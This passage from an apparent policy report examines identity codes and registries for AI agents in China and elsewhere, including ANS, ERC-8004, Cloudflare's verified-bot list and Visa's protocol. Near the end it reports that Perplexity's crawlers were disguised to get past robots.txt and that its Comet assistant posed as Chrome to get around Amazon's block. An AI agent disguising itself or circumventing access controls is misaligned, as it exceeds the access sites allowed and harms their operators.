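5. If something changes or goes wrong, the provider can update the agent's record, suspend it, reactivate it or revoke it.

Suspension is a useful addition to the usual options of leaving an agent alone or revoking it. A provider could suspend an agent as soon as a hotel complained about false bookings, then restore it if the complaint turned out to be wrong.

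The fourth step protects only services that take part. The Lisbon agent could have avoided that step by filling in the form on an ordinary website, as a person would.

The ministry does not explain who appoints the registration service providers, what their verification involves or who pays them. These details will largely determine how easily someone could capture the system. Large companies have already had a say in the design. Ma's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* names Huawei among the drafters and among 27 organisations that officials chose in December 2025 to test the protocols.

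### What a code may contain

The ministry describes the codes as hierarchical, with one code for each agent, but does not give their format. The best public clue is a technical draft from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents*, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force in January. It divides an agent network into the same five areas as the national standard, with one small change of name, so the two designs are probably closely related. The draft lists five things that a code may contain:

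| Part of the code | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Registration centre | Who holds the agent's account and can suspend it |
| Agent provider | Which organisation supplies the agent |
| Serial number of the agent | Which of that organisation's agents it was |
| Serial number of the instance | Which running copy it was |
| Check code | Whether someone has mistyped the code |

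The instance number would matter most in a case like Lisbon's, because without it every copy of a booking agent would show the same code. The codes issued so far seem to identify products or long-running agents rather than individual instances, because there are few of them and a single busy service can start more than 2,000 instances in a day.

Liu and colleagues also expect many registration centres, each responsible for keeping its own codes unique. Putting the centre's number in the code prevents two centres from issuing the same code, much as area codes do for telephone numbers. But some body has to allocate the centre numbers, and it would be the root of the system. In the draft, centres can keep lists of other centres they trust, and searching for agents across centres is optional, so even codes in the same format might not work everywhere.

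### The policy opinions of May 2026

On 8 May, two weeks before the date on the standard, the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (which plans the economy) issued policy opinions on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides a translation.

The opinions tell officials to "explore" platforms where agents would register a digital identity and declare their abilities. The platforms would also support enquiries about an agent's developer, how it runs and which compliance certificates it has.

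Under a separate passage, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents in sensitive sectors and key industries, and to apply measures there such as filing, testing and product recalls. Lower-risk uses, such as office work and entertainment, would rely mainly on self-assessment, reporting and the rules of the platforms that offer the agents.

An agent may need both a filing and an identity code because they serve different purposes. A hospital's diagnostic agent, for example, could have a filing that permits its use, a code that identifies it to other agents, and a generative AI filing for its underlying model. The registration platforms could link these records if they listed compliance certificates, as the opinions suggest.

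Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), which the central government published on its website, describes the opinions as guidelines and gives no starting date. The passages on registration and filing set tasks for officials and contain no deadline for companies. Some guides to Chinese regulation describe the opinions as enforceable from 15 July 2026, but the official announcement does not support this.

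The first codes came later that month, at a ceremony in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district. Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), citing state television, reports that more than 2,000 agents in key industries received one. The article does not name the agents, their owners or the providers that checked them.

### A second network from the same ministry

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has since opened its own network. Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* (2026) reported on 9 October that the network had begun trial operation and was accepting applications from companies, universities and individual developers. Centres in Beijing, Xiamen and elsewhere register identifiers, verify identities, look up agents' addresses and help agents find each other. The national standard also covers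 nearly all of these tasks.

The October announcement mentions neither GB/Z 185-2026 nor any arrangement for accepting the standard's codes. CAICT may be one of the standard's registration service providers, which would make the two systems one. But its other work suggests that it tends to build separate systems. According to CAICT, one of its laboratories has released an "Agent Security Link" protocol with a financial industry alliance and more than twenty companies.

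A CAICT researcher has also designed a complete registry. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes a public pilot in which registrars check applicants, a root accepts or rejects each entry, and separate "discovery" services answer searches. A committee can decide who runs these services and record its decisions on a blockchain. A discovery service permitted to list manufacturing agents could not start listing medical ones. The design has its own identifier format, and the paper does not establish whether CAICT's October network uses the design.

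Xu warns that if every operator sets its own rules for identity and admission, "the ecosystem fragments quickly". The proposed remedy is to add adapters to existing systems so that agents can keep their current identities. Adapters would be a sensible way to connect the academy's network to the national codes, but both operators would have to agree on which checks to trust.

### A third system that hides the owner

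*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes another state system, a national identity layer that takes a different approach to privacy and was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which manages the country's .cn domain names, operates the system with a joint venture majority-owned by the State Information Center. Two of the researchers work for CNNIC and the State Information Center.

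An owner has to prove their identity only once, to an online service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police. The new system then receives a reference number for the owner that no other service uses. The owner links each agent's public key to that number, and CNNIC gives the agent a name people can remember.

The Ministry of Public Security knows whom the reference belongs to, and the State Information Center knows which agents are linked to it. Neither agency has the other's information, and a hotel that receives a booking gets none of it. To find the owner, an investigator needs a legal order for each agency. This arrangement, which He and colleagues call "split-knowledge binding", is a detailed version of the licence-plate idea.

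Services that want accountability can require the agent to sign each request. A revoked credential then stops working at the next request, which is much faster than waiting for websites to update their blocklists. But each service can link all of an agent's signed requests over time, and revocation does not protect services that don't ask for signatures. A fraudster could also pay someone else to register as the owner.

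He and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that the agencies' records are kept apart by procedure rather than cryptography, so a state that controls both agencies could combine them. They argue that ordering two agencies to share their records would at least leave a record of the order in each. This protects people only if an independent body can examine those orders, and the paper leaves open whether China's legal system allows this. The split also offers less protection in criminal investigations, because the ministry in charge of the police already holds one of the two sets of records.

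### Fragmentation inside one state

| System | Who runs it | What an agent receives | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standard | Registration service providers | A code, an account and a credential | More than 2,000 codes by July 2026 |
| CAICT's network | CAICT | An identifier, with verification and lookup | Trial operation since October 2026 |
| National identity layer | The State Information Center's joint venture, with CNNIC | A readable name and a hidden link to its owner | Public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 |

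The overlap follows the divisions within China's bureaucracy, as each of the three authorities that signed the May opinions has at least one body working on agent identity. The industry ministry oversees both the institute that drafted the standard and CAICT. The State Information Center belongs to the National Development and Reform Commission, and CNNIC answers to the Cyberspace Administration.

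Unless the systems recognise each other, a hotel chain that wants to accept every registered Chinese agent may have to check three records, and a revocation in one may not appear in the other two.

To prevent this, the industry ministry could order its two institutes to accept each other's entries, and officials could match company-owned agents by the registration number every Chinese company has. Bringing in the third system would be harder, because it involves other ministries and is designed to hide the link between an agent and its owner. The government may also be letting several designs run before it chooses one. Geopolitechs describes the government's general approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way".

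### Whether codes will become compulsory

GB/Z marks a guidance document, the weakest kind of Chinese national standard, so the standard does not oblige anyone to get a code. Guidance can still become a requirement in practice, as the content security standard for chatbots has. Regulators could ask for an identity code whenever a company files an agent for use in a hospital or a bank. The May opinions also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, so a first requirement is most likely in those sectors.

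China has already gone further with humanoid robots, each of which must have a 29-digit code giving its country, maker, model and serial number. CGTN reports that the rule is "no code, no market access" and that more than 28,000 robots have codes. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) explains that anyone can scan a robot's code with a phone to see its maker, model and production date. Software is harder to control than machines, so for agents the government would have to rely on app stores, cloud companies and payment services to turn away those without codes.

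It is also unclear who may look up an agent's code. The industry ministry says users will be able to identify an agent, what it does and how far to trust it, which implies a public lookup. It does not say whether users will see the owner's name. A company's name could usually be public without much harm, but an individual's name could reveal who they are to every service their agent visits. The third system has a clear answer to this problem, which the national standard could adopt.

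### Foreign agents and Southeast Asia

None of the three operators has made clear whether a foreign company can register an agent. The third system depends on an identity check by China's police ministry, which many foreign owners could not or would not complete. An American AI travel agent that could not get a code might still reach Chinese websites but be shut out of dealings between registered agents.

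China wants other countries to use the standard. An English translation is public, Russian and Arabic versions are planned, and Yicai reports that China will work with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and other regions to promote it.

A country can adopt the format without giving China any control. Vietnam, for example, could appoint its own registration service providers and issue its own codes. If Vietnamese companies instead got their codes from Chinese providers, a decision in Beijing could suspend a Vietnamese bank's agent. Governments in the region should therefore decide who appoints the providers before they adopt the standard.

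Huawei helped to draft China's national standard, but it and Lenovo, another Chinese company, have also joined a rival Linux Foundation association that develops common protocols for agents. Their membership gives both sides a practical reason to make the systems compatible, since a company that sells agents in China and abroad would otherwise have to build for two identity systems.

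## Agent registries modelled on domain names and blockchains

China's ministries can order institutes and companies to take part in an identity system. Designers elsewhere lack that power. Several have modelled their registries on the internet's domain name system, which works worldwide although no single government runs it. Others have tried to do without a central operator.

### How domain names are governed

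ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a California non-profit that sets policy and decides which top-level domains, such as .com and .org, can exist. For most of them, it contracts with a registry operator, such as Verisign for .com, to keep the authoritative list of names under that ending. Registrars such as GoDaddy sell names to the public and enter them in the operator's list.

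A hotel that buys a .com name pays its registrar, which passes part of the money to Verisign, the registry operator, and both companies pay fees to ICANN. The hotel can keep its name if it switches to a cheaper registrar, but it cannot switch registry operators because only Verisign keeps the .com list. Competition therefore protects the hotel from a bad registrar, but the hotel needs ICANN to protect it from a bad registry operator.

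A domain name reveals little about its holder. Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, calls the organisation "pretty laissez-faire" because it leaves checks on registrants to each registry. Only governments and educational institutions can get names under .gov and .edu, but anyone who pays can have a .org name. Names are also leased, so if a holder stops paying, someone else can take the name.

### The contest for .agent

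In 2026 ICANN accepted applications for new top-level domains for the first time since 2012. Thirteen applicants are seeking .agent, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's domain subsidiary, according to CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs*. ICANN has not approved any of them. The period for objections runs until 16 March 2027, according to Guillon's *New gTLDs* (2026), and Dyson hopes for a decision later that year.

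A group called the Agent Community wants to use .agent as a registry of accountable agents. The group would verify the person or organisation behind each agent and the domain through which the agent operates, according to its *One-pager* (2026). A public signal would show whether the operator was in good standing under the group's rules. Nemethi (2026), in *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took*, adds that an operator's identity could stay private until someone had a genuine need for it.

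The group is relying on a rule that favours communities. If an independent panel finds that its application meets ICANN's criteria, the group can take priority over commercial applicants instead of bidding against them. Dyson says the group could not afford to win an auction, and that applying alone costs at least $500,000. The group reported 29,514 members in June, including 8,231 organisations, and companies such as Hugging Face and Replit have endorsed its bid. But joining is free and takes less than a minute, so the membership count is weak evidence of a real community.

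Dyson discloses a non-financial interest in the outcome as an advocate and named adviser of the group. Dyson argues that people whose profits depend on agents should not write the rules for them, and would require anyone who registers an agent to carry liability insurance, which would give the insurer a financial reason to check the agent.

Agent Community's *Why agents need names* warns that a company that controls agent names could decide which agents people can find and which count as verified. This is a fair objection to letting OpenAI or Meta run .agent, since their rivals would have to rent names from a competitor. But the warning exaggerates the power of a single domain ending. A company can run its agents under the .com name it already has, and Agent Community itself wants to offer verification to owners of any domain. In July the group was still designing its governance, so outsiders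 could not yet judge how well it would resist capture.

### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS), described in the draft *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), works with any domain name, so its future does not depend on who wins the .agent top-level domain. The draft expired in October, but work continues at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The foundation announced in June that it intended to launch ANS (Linux Foundation, 2026). According to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, a technical steering committee now guides the project, and the specifications are still drafts.

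To register an agent, a company sends a registration authority the agent's domain name, version number and an address where the agent accepts requests. The authority then has the company place a code on the domain, which only someone who controls the domain can do.

The agent receives a server certificate for the domain, the kind ordinary websites use, and an identity certificate for this particular version of the agent. The authority then writes the registration to an append-only public log, meaning that the log's operator can add entries but cannot change old ones without detection.

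GoDaddy, where Courtney works, already runs an ANS registry. According to GoDaddy's *Discover Verified*, the company's own certificate authority signs the server certificates. So one company can sell the domain, register the agent and issue its server certificate.

### One lookup from name to key

Suppose a traveller's agent has to pay a deposit to a hotel's agent. The hotel's agent has an ANS name made up of the prefix "ans", the version number 1.2.0 and the domain booking.hotel.example. The traveller's agent would check it in four steps:

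1. It looks up a record labelled "_ans" under the hotel's domain. The record gives the agent's version, the protocol it uses and where to find a description of it.
2. It connects to the hotel's server, which presents its server certificate. This contains a public key. The traveller's software checks that a recognised authority signed the certificate and that the server holds the matching private key. Courtney and colleagues call this level of checking Bronze.
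3. It looks up another record that contains a digital fingerprint of the correct certificate. Signatures protect this record from tampering. If the fingerprints match, the check reaches Silver. An impostor who had tricked a certificate authority would fail here.
4. It follows a third record, "_ans-badge", to the log entry for version 1.2.0. The entry shows whether the registration is still active and repeats the certificate's fingerprint. A mathematical proof shows that the entry really is in the log. This is Gold.

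The traveller's agent now has a public key that the certificate authority, the domain's records and the log all link to the same name. It can accept Bronze for a cheap purchase and require Gold for an expensive one.

The hotel can also check the traveller's agent by asking for its identity certificate. The Lisbon booking site would have needed this check because the unknown agent initiated contact. The certificate would have shown the agent's domain and version, but not which running copy made a booking unless the operator had given each copy its own name.

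### What the public log can prove

The log's proof relies on fingerprints computed from other fingerprints. Suppose the log has eight entries. The software computes a fingerprint for each entry, then one for each pair, then one for each group of four, and then one for the whole log, which the operator signs and publishes. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies just three fingerprints: those for entry 4, for entries 1 and 2 together, and for entries 5 to 8 together. The traveller's software combines them with the fingerprint of entry 3 and checks that the result matches the published one.

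A log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* fingerprints, so a billion entries need about 30, which take up less than a kilobyte. Changing one old entry would change the fingerprint of the whole log, so anyone who had saved an earlier fingerprint could detect the change.

The same company may run both the registration authority and the log, which would let it forge entries with no independent check. Courtney and colleagues propose publishing the log's fingerprint on an outside ledger. This would stop the company from changing old entries, but it could still add new false ones. Those would be public, so the domain's real owner could find them.

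A correct entry can mislead too. Courtney and colleagues give the example of a company's agent about to send $50,000 to a supplier when an attacker sets up a similar-looking domain with a valid certificate. ANS does not fully solve this, because the attacker can register the similar domain in ANS too. The supplier could add a Legal Entity Identifier, an official number for an organisation, but ANS makes this optional.

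The version number is also reliable only if the company is honest. A company must register again whenever it changes its agent's software, but one that switched to another model without doing so could keep presenting the old certificate. Courtney and colleagues leave for future work a technical way to prove which software an agent is running.

The registration authority can permanently revoke an agent. It can also temporarily hide an agent from search services if more than one outside monitor reports a problem and the authority confirms it. The companies that control an agent's domain name can also take the agent offline by suspending the name.

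Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at CNNIC, which manages China's .cn names, propose a similar design in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*. They add a top layer, the "Agent Root", which would admit registries and could revoke a malicious or compromised one. Search services would then stop listing the revoked registry's agents, so whoever controlled the root could remove thousands of agents from search with one decision.

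### A registry with no off switch

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) copies the structure of the domain name system more closely. A governance authority would play the role that ICANN plays for domain names, one registry operator would keep the records, and competing registrars would enrol agents. Drake submitted the design to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual draft, which anyone can submit and which carries no endorsement from the organisation. Drake runs 1id.com, the registrar testing the system, as well as the trial registry and two services that accept its credentials.

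Each agent would get a permanent identifier of 20 random letters, all consonants so that no identifier spells a word. The 19 permitted letters allow 19²⁰, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, combinations. Drake wants identifiers to be worthless as names because people would otherwise register thousands and keep the attractive ones. Readable names would cost money, and the fees would help pay for the system.

Mass registration would be hardest at the top two levels of assurance, where an agent proves its identity with a physical security chip or token that can support only one identity. A person who wanted a thousand such identities would need a thousand devices. Drake insists on a single registry because the same chip could otherwise obtain an identity from each registry.

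The limit has two weaknesses. Agents with cloud-based or software keys can register at lower levels, which require no physical device. A dishonest registrar could also invent chips that don't exist, and Drake acknowledges that the central registry could not detect this by itself.

Nobody, including the governance authority, could erase or revoke an agent's identity. An owner could mark an agent as retired. The authority could expel a registrar, but doing so would affect every agent the registrar served. Making identities permanent protects an honest agent from a captured registry, but it would also have left the Lisbon hotels without a central way to stop the false bookings, because each service would have had to decide for itself to refuse the agent.

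### NANDA and ERC-8004

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lead NANDA, short for Networked Agents and Decentralized AI. *Beyond DNS* (2025) describes its index, which holds short records that point to longer signed descriptions called AgentFacts. Each record is at most 120 bytes, according to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025), so a billion of them would need about 120 gigabytes. Because the details are in the AgentFacts, an agent can move or change its keys without a new entry in the index.

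The NANDA index, which its designers call a quilt, lets a company or government list agents directly or have the index redirect to a separate registry, such as the company directories that Microsoft and others run. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) explains that the index has offered sign-in through Google and let owners create, edit and delete their own entries. A design meant to avoid central control can therefore still end up relying on a large company's login. Signing in also doesn't by itself limit how many agents a person can list.

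ERC-8004's identity registry runs on blockchains. It opened on Ethereum in January 2026 and on other networks soon afterwards. Anyone can add an entry by paying a transaction fee to create a token, which receives the next available number. The owner can link the token to a file that describes the agent and its services, but does not have to.

Ethereum's *ERC 8004* lets the owner of an agent's identity token transfer it or let someone else manage it. A buyer could therefore acquire an agent's identity and its good reputation, although the system clears the old payment address on transfer.

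ERC-8004 has no operator who reviews entries or handles requests to remove them, but someone may still control the registry. RNWY, a vendor in this market, describes the registry's standard software as upgradeable. Whoever can upgrade it could change the rules for every entry on the same network, so users need to know who that is.

| Scheme | Who can make an entry | Who can remove it | What limits mass registration |
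|---|---|---|---|
| .agent, as the Agent Community proposes | A verified person or organisation | The registry, under its rules | Identity checks |
| ANS | Anyone who controls a domain | The owner or the registration authority | The price of domains, though subdomains are free |
| Drake's registry | An agent that a registrar has checked | Nobody | One identity per device at the top levels |
| NANDA index | Anyone with an account | The entry's owner | Whatever limits the index sets on accounts |
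| ERC-8004 | Anyone | No operator | A small fee |

A travel company might reasonably register thousands of agents, and if they all used its domain, a hotel could block them together. The danger is that one person could register thousands of agents that appear to belong to unrelated parties. ANS offers some protection because each unrelated-looking domain costs money, but ERC-8004 offers much less because a new wallet is free.

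### How many ERC-8004 agents are active

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every registration on the three busiest networks up to 13 May 2026.

| Network | Registrations | Never given a description file | Valid file listing at least one service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% |

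Roughly 12,000 of the 173,473 entries, or 7%, therefore had a valid file and claimed to offer a service. The number of working agents may be lower still, because listing a service does not prove that it works.

Nearly half of the Ethereum entries came from 446 transactions that each registered several agents at once, with a maximum of 182. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents there. Some of this concentration is innocent. For example, an account on Base associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

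The registry has kept growing. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found 386,665 identities across 26 networks on 3 August. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 530,266 registrations by 1 September. The two studies covered different sets of networks, so the difference between their totals is a poor measure of growth.

*Web3 x AI Agents* identifies two ways people inflate the number of registered agents. Some register one agent from each of many wallets, apparently hoping to receive free tokens. Others register dozens of agents from one wallet. A limit on registrations per wallet would stop only the second group.

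ERC-8004 also has a registry of ratings, which could in theory help users pick out the good agents. But it accepts almost any number as a rating, so a single reviewer can set an agent's simple average to almost any value. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the rating needed to move the average to a target *t* is:

new rating = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of such manipulation at between a quarter of a cent and six cents across networks. The designers of ERC-8004 warn against unfiltered averages and expect users to choose which reviewers to trust. But Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the network, as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. On Base, removing the flagged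 reviewers' ratings left 87% of rated agents with no ratings.

### The attempted sale of .org

Most of these schemes are too new to show how a registry resists capture, but the domain system has faced a serious test. The Public Interest Registry, a non-profit, keeps the list of .org names, which numbered about ten million in 2019. That November its parent, the Internet Society, agreed to sell it to the private-equity firm Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion. ICANN's role was to approve or refuse the sale, although Dyson, who joined the campaign against it, describes it as ICANN's attempt to sell the registry.

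The sale would have turned the .org registry into a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. Charities could not easily leave .org, because they would have lost the web and email addresses their supporters knew. ICANN had removed the limits on .org prices a few months earlier. Ethos offered to hold increases to an average of 10% a year for eight years, which would still have let prices more than double (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1).

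Charities and digital rights groups campaigned against the deal. California's attorney general, who supervises non-profits in the state, wrote to ICANN on 15 April 2020 urging it to refuse. ICANN's board refused on 30 April. It could block the sale because the registry's contract with ICANN required ICANN's consent to a change of control.

A non-profit had agreed to sell .org, so non-profit status alone did not protect it. The power to veto the sale belonged to an outside body that had no share in the proceeds and answered to a public official. The campaign against the sale also mattered, and it could succeed only because the public learned of the deal before it closed.

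An agent registry would need the same protections:

- An independent body must have a contractual right to refuse a sale or a change of purpose.
- A public authority must be able to hold that body to its mission.
- The registry must announce a proposed sale early enough for users to object.
- Someone else must hold a current copy of the records, so that the independent body can appoint a new operator if necessary.

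The .agent domain comes closest to meeting these conditions because its winner will have a contract with ICANN. But a veto over a later sale would do little to reassure OpenAI's rivals if OpenAI won the domain at the start. ANS has a steering committee for its specifications, but Courtney and colleagues leave fees, disputes and control of the top certificates to a future paper. They also don't describe a veto over the sale of a registration authority. Drake's design includes backup records and a way to replace the operator, but the authority that would order the replacement does not exist yet.

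Xu's Chinese design divides the power to admit registrars differently, between a committee and a root. A registrar needs both the committee's approval and a credential from the root, so a buyer who took over only one of them could not admit registrars.

### What happens to users when schemes compete

Some of the schemes can work together. DNS-AID, also hosted by the Linux Foundation, helps software find an agent through its domain, while ANS checks the agent's identity. A domain owner can publish records for both without conflict.

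Other proposals would leave a hotel's agent with several unrelated identities: an ANS name, a string of consonants under Drake's scheme and a different number on each blockchain. Its record would be split among them, as already happens within ERC-8004. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the ratings of the same agents on different networks. Ethereum's *Minimal Agent Registry*, a rival proposal, would let anyone set up another registry, which could split the records further.

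Competition between registries may lower prices and let agents' owners leave an operator that treats them badly. But it also lets a fraudster choose the weakest scheme. If the Lisbon booking site accepted both ANS and ERC-8004, someone whose ANS certificate had been revoked could return with a new blockchain identity. If the site accepted only the largest scheme, it would shut out honest agents from the others and make that scheme's operator harder to challenge.

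Domain names could reduce this problem, because an agent can use the same domain in several schemes. A website could then record complaints by domain, no matter which registry vouched for the agent. Drake objects that domains expire and change hands, so a new owner might inherit an old owner's reputation. ANS tries to prevent this by revoking an agent's registration when it detects that control of the domain has changed. A website with its own complaint record would also have to check for a change of control, or it might block a new owner's agent over complaints about the previous owner.

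## Lists of approved agents run by companies

A website that has to choose between rival identity schemes can leave the choice to the company that already filters its traffic. Cloudflare filters traffic for more than 20% of web domains, according to Lee and Becker in *Your site, your rules*. Requests to these sites pass through Cloudflare's computers first, so Cloudflare can turn an agent away before it reaches the site. The company keeps a list of approved bots and agents, and by default blocks other bots that it recognises.

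### How an agent signs a web request

Cloudflare proposed a system called Web Bot Auth in May 2025. It applies public-key signatures to ordinary web requests, and was still a draft in September 2026, according to the security company Prosopo (2026). Suppose a travel company wants its booking agent to use a hotel's website, which is behind Cloudflare:

1. The travel company creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file at a standard location on its own domain.
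2. It applies to join Cloudflare's list and says where the file is.
3. The agent's software adds three lines to each request. One gives the location of the public key, another states what the signature covers and when it expires, and the third is the signature itself.
4. Cloudflare fetches the public key, rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks that the signature matches and has not expired.
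5. Cloudflare then applies the hotel's rules for that kind of agent.

The signed text includes the hotel's domain name, so a dishonest hotel could not reuse the signature to enter another site. *web-bot-auth*, a guide to the protocol, notes that Cloudflare recommends an expiry time of about one minute but does not check nonces, the one-time numbers that would expose a copied request. Someone who copied a signed request could therefore resend it to the same hotel within that minute. The signature also does not have to cover what the agent types into a form, such as the guest's name.

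Since a signature does not identify the user, Cloudflare labels each entry as "direct" if only its operator can send requests, or as an "intermediary" if many users can. Lee and Becker point out that a website may trust the payment company Stripe without trusting everyone who has built a weekend project with Stripe's tools. Cloudflare is testing an extra line in the request that would pass on information about whoever is behind the request. Lee and Becker acknowledge that this may not suit people who need to stay anonymous.

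### How Cloudflare decides which agents to list

Cloudflare introduced a separate class of "signed agents" in 2025. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defined these as agents that users direct, that run on a platform that signs their requests, and that comply with the company's policy. On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare merged them into its older list of "Verified" bots, which also includes search engines and monitoring services.

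Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires an agent joining its list to identify itself honestly, through Web Bot Auth or an older method such as a published list of network addresses. The agent must also behave well, which includes sending requests at a reasonable rate and obeying robots.txt, the file that sets out which pages of a website bots may visit.

An operator applies through a form in Cloudflare's customer dashboard. Until August 2026, an employee reviewed each application, and applicants had to email support to learn their application's status. The number of new bots submitted each year has grown about sevenfold since 2023, so the first checks are now automatic. According to Laxman's *BotBase for Operators*, the software looks for duplicates, checks that the agent's name is distinctive and tests its method of identification. It passes doubtful cases to staff. A rejected applicant receives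 the reasons and can correct and resubmit the application.

The approval process has become much more open, but Cloudflare still makes every decision, and its published rules describe no way to appeal to anyone outside the company. The rules also let Cloudflare remove an agent on broad grounds, including having an unpatched security flaw or sending traffic that does not match its stated purpose. Most software has an unpatched flaw at some point, so Cloudflare could use that ground to remove almost any agent.

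Small operators may struggle to get listed. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* says that applicants must reach a minimum volume of traffic and that Cloudflare removes entries that become inactive. Agent Community wants to run its own verification scheme under .agent, so it stands to gain from this criticism. But a volume requirement would favour established companies, because a new agent cannot build up traffic on sites that block it.

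Cloudflare has also begun to check agents after it lists them. Its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (October 2026) describes a system that evaluates whether listed agents obey robots.txt and respond properly when a website tells them to slow down. This addresses a weakness of most of the registries described so far, which check an applicant once and then wait for complaints.

Being on the list no longer guarantees an agent access to a website. Before July 2026, Cloudflare's default settings let in every verified bot, but now each website chooses which categories to admit. Since 15 September, Cloudflare's default for new customers' websites has been to block agents from pages with advertisements, even if the agents are on the list. A new hotel site will therefore block honest booking agents from those pages unless its owner changes the setting.

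### Perplexity's removal from the list

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to get into sites that had told them to stay out. Search Engine Journal reported that Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of approved agents and began to block the disguised traffic. When Cloudflare ran the test it had used on Perplexity on ChatGPT, OpenAI's crawler read the robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers are asked not to visit, and stopped.

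Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misattributed millions of requests and did not understand how AI assistants work, according to Daring Fireball (2025). They disagreed partly about what robots.txt should cover. A program that collects pages for a search index is clearly a crawler, but one that opens a single page because a user asked about it is closer to a browser.

Cloudflare gathered the evidence, judged it and imposed the penalty, with no outside body to hear Perplexity's objection. Losing trusted status across Cloudflare's network, which Lee and Becker describe as "a deterrent with teeth", was a serious penalty for a company that depends on reading websites.

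### Visa's and Microsoft's lists

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. It uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth to help shops distinguish approved shopping agents from malicious bots. A shop checks the signature against public keys in a directory that Visa runs, according to Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) explained*. Further signatures can help the shop recognise the customer and take the payment, although the protocol does not move money. Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe were among its twelve launch partners.

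Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how shops can recognise "Visa-approved" agents, but not how developers get their agents approved. Visa has less reason than a shop to care which products an agent recommends. But it earns money from card payments, so it could have a reason to refuse agents that steer customers towards cheaper ways to pay.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives an agent an identity in the same directory that a company uses for its employees' accounts. Microsoft supplies the software, but the company's own administrators decide which agents to admit and which files and services each may use. They can also disable an agent that misbehaves.

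| | Cloudflare | Visa | Microsoft Entra Agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves an agent | Cloudflare | Visa | The organisation that uses it |
| Who relies on the approval | Websites behind Cloudflare | Shops that use the protocol | The organisation's own systems |
| Main condition | Honest identification and good behaviour | Visa's approval, on terms its guide for shops does not give | The organisation's own rules |
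| What a refused developer can do | Read the reasons and reapply | The guide describes no appeal | Ask the organisation to reconsider |

The lack of an outside appeal matters least for Entra, because a refusal there affects only one organisation and the developer can still sell to others. A refusal by Cloudflare can affect an agent on a fifth of the web's domains.

An agent on one of these lists is not automatically included on the others. The Agentic Resource Discovery specification is meant to let software search several directories at once. This would make it easier to find an agent listed only in a small directory, but each website would still have to decide whether to trust that directory's checks.

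### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity also makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. The dispute with Amazon began in November 2024, before Comet existed, over a Perplexity feature that bought goods through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's assistant operating in customers' own accounts.

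A browser identifies itself to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so the assistant looked like a human customer. Amazon blocked it on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

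On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) to identify its assistant and to "respect decisions Amazon makes regarding agentic activities". Amazon sued four days later under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian law, both of which target hacking.

Amazon argued that an attacker could hijack Comet and steal customers' data. It also complained that the assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, and that Amazon had to filter out the assistant's page views before charging advertisers. Perplexity replied that users' passwords never left their devices and that Amazon mainly wanted to protect its advertising.

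In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser, a temporary ban while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, as Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reported. The ban never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026).

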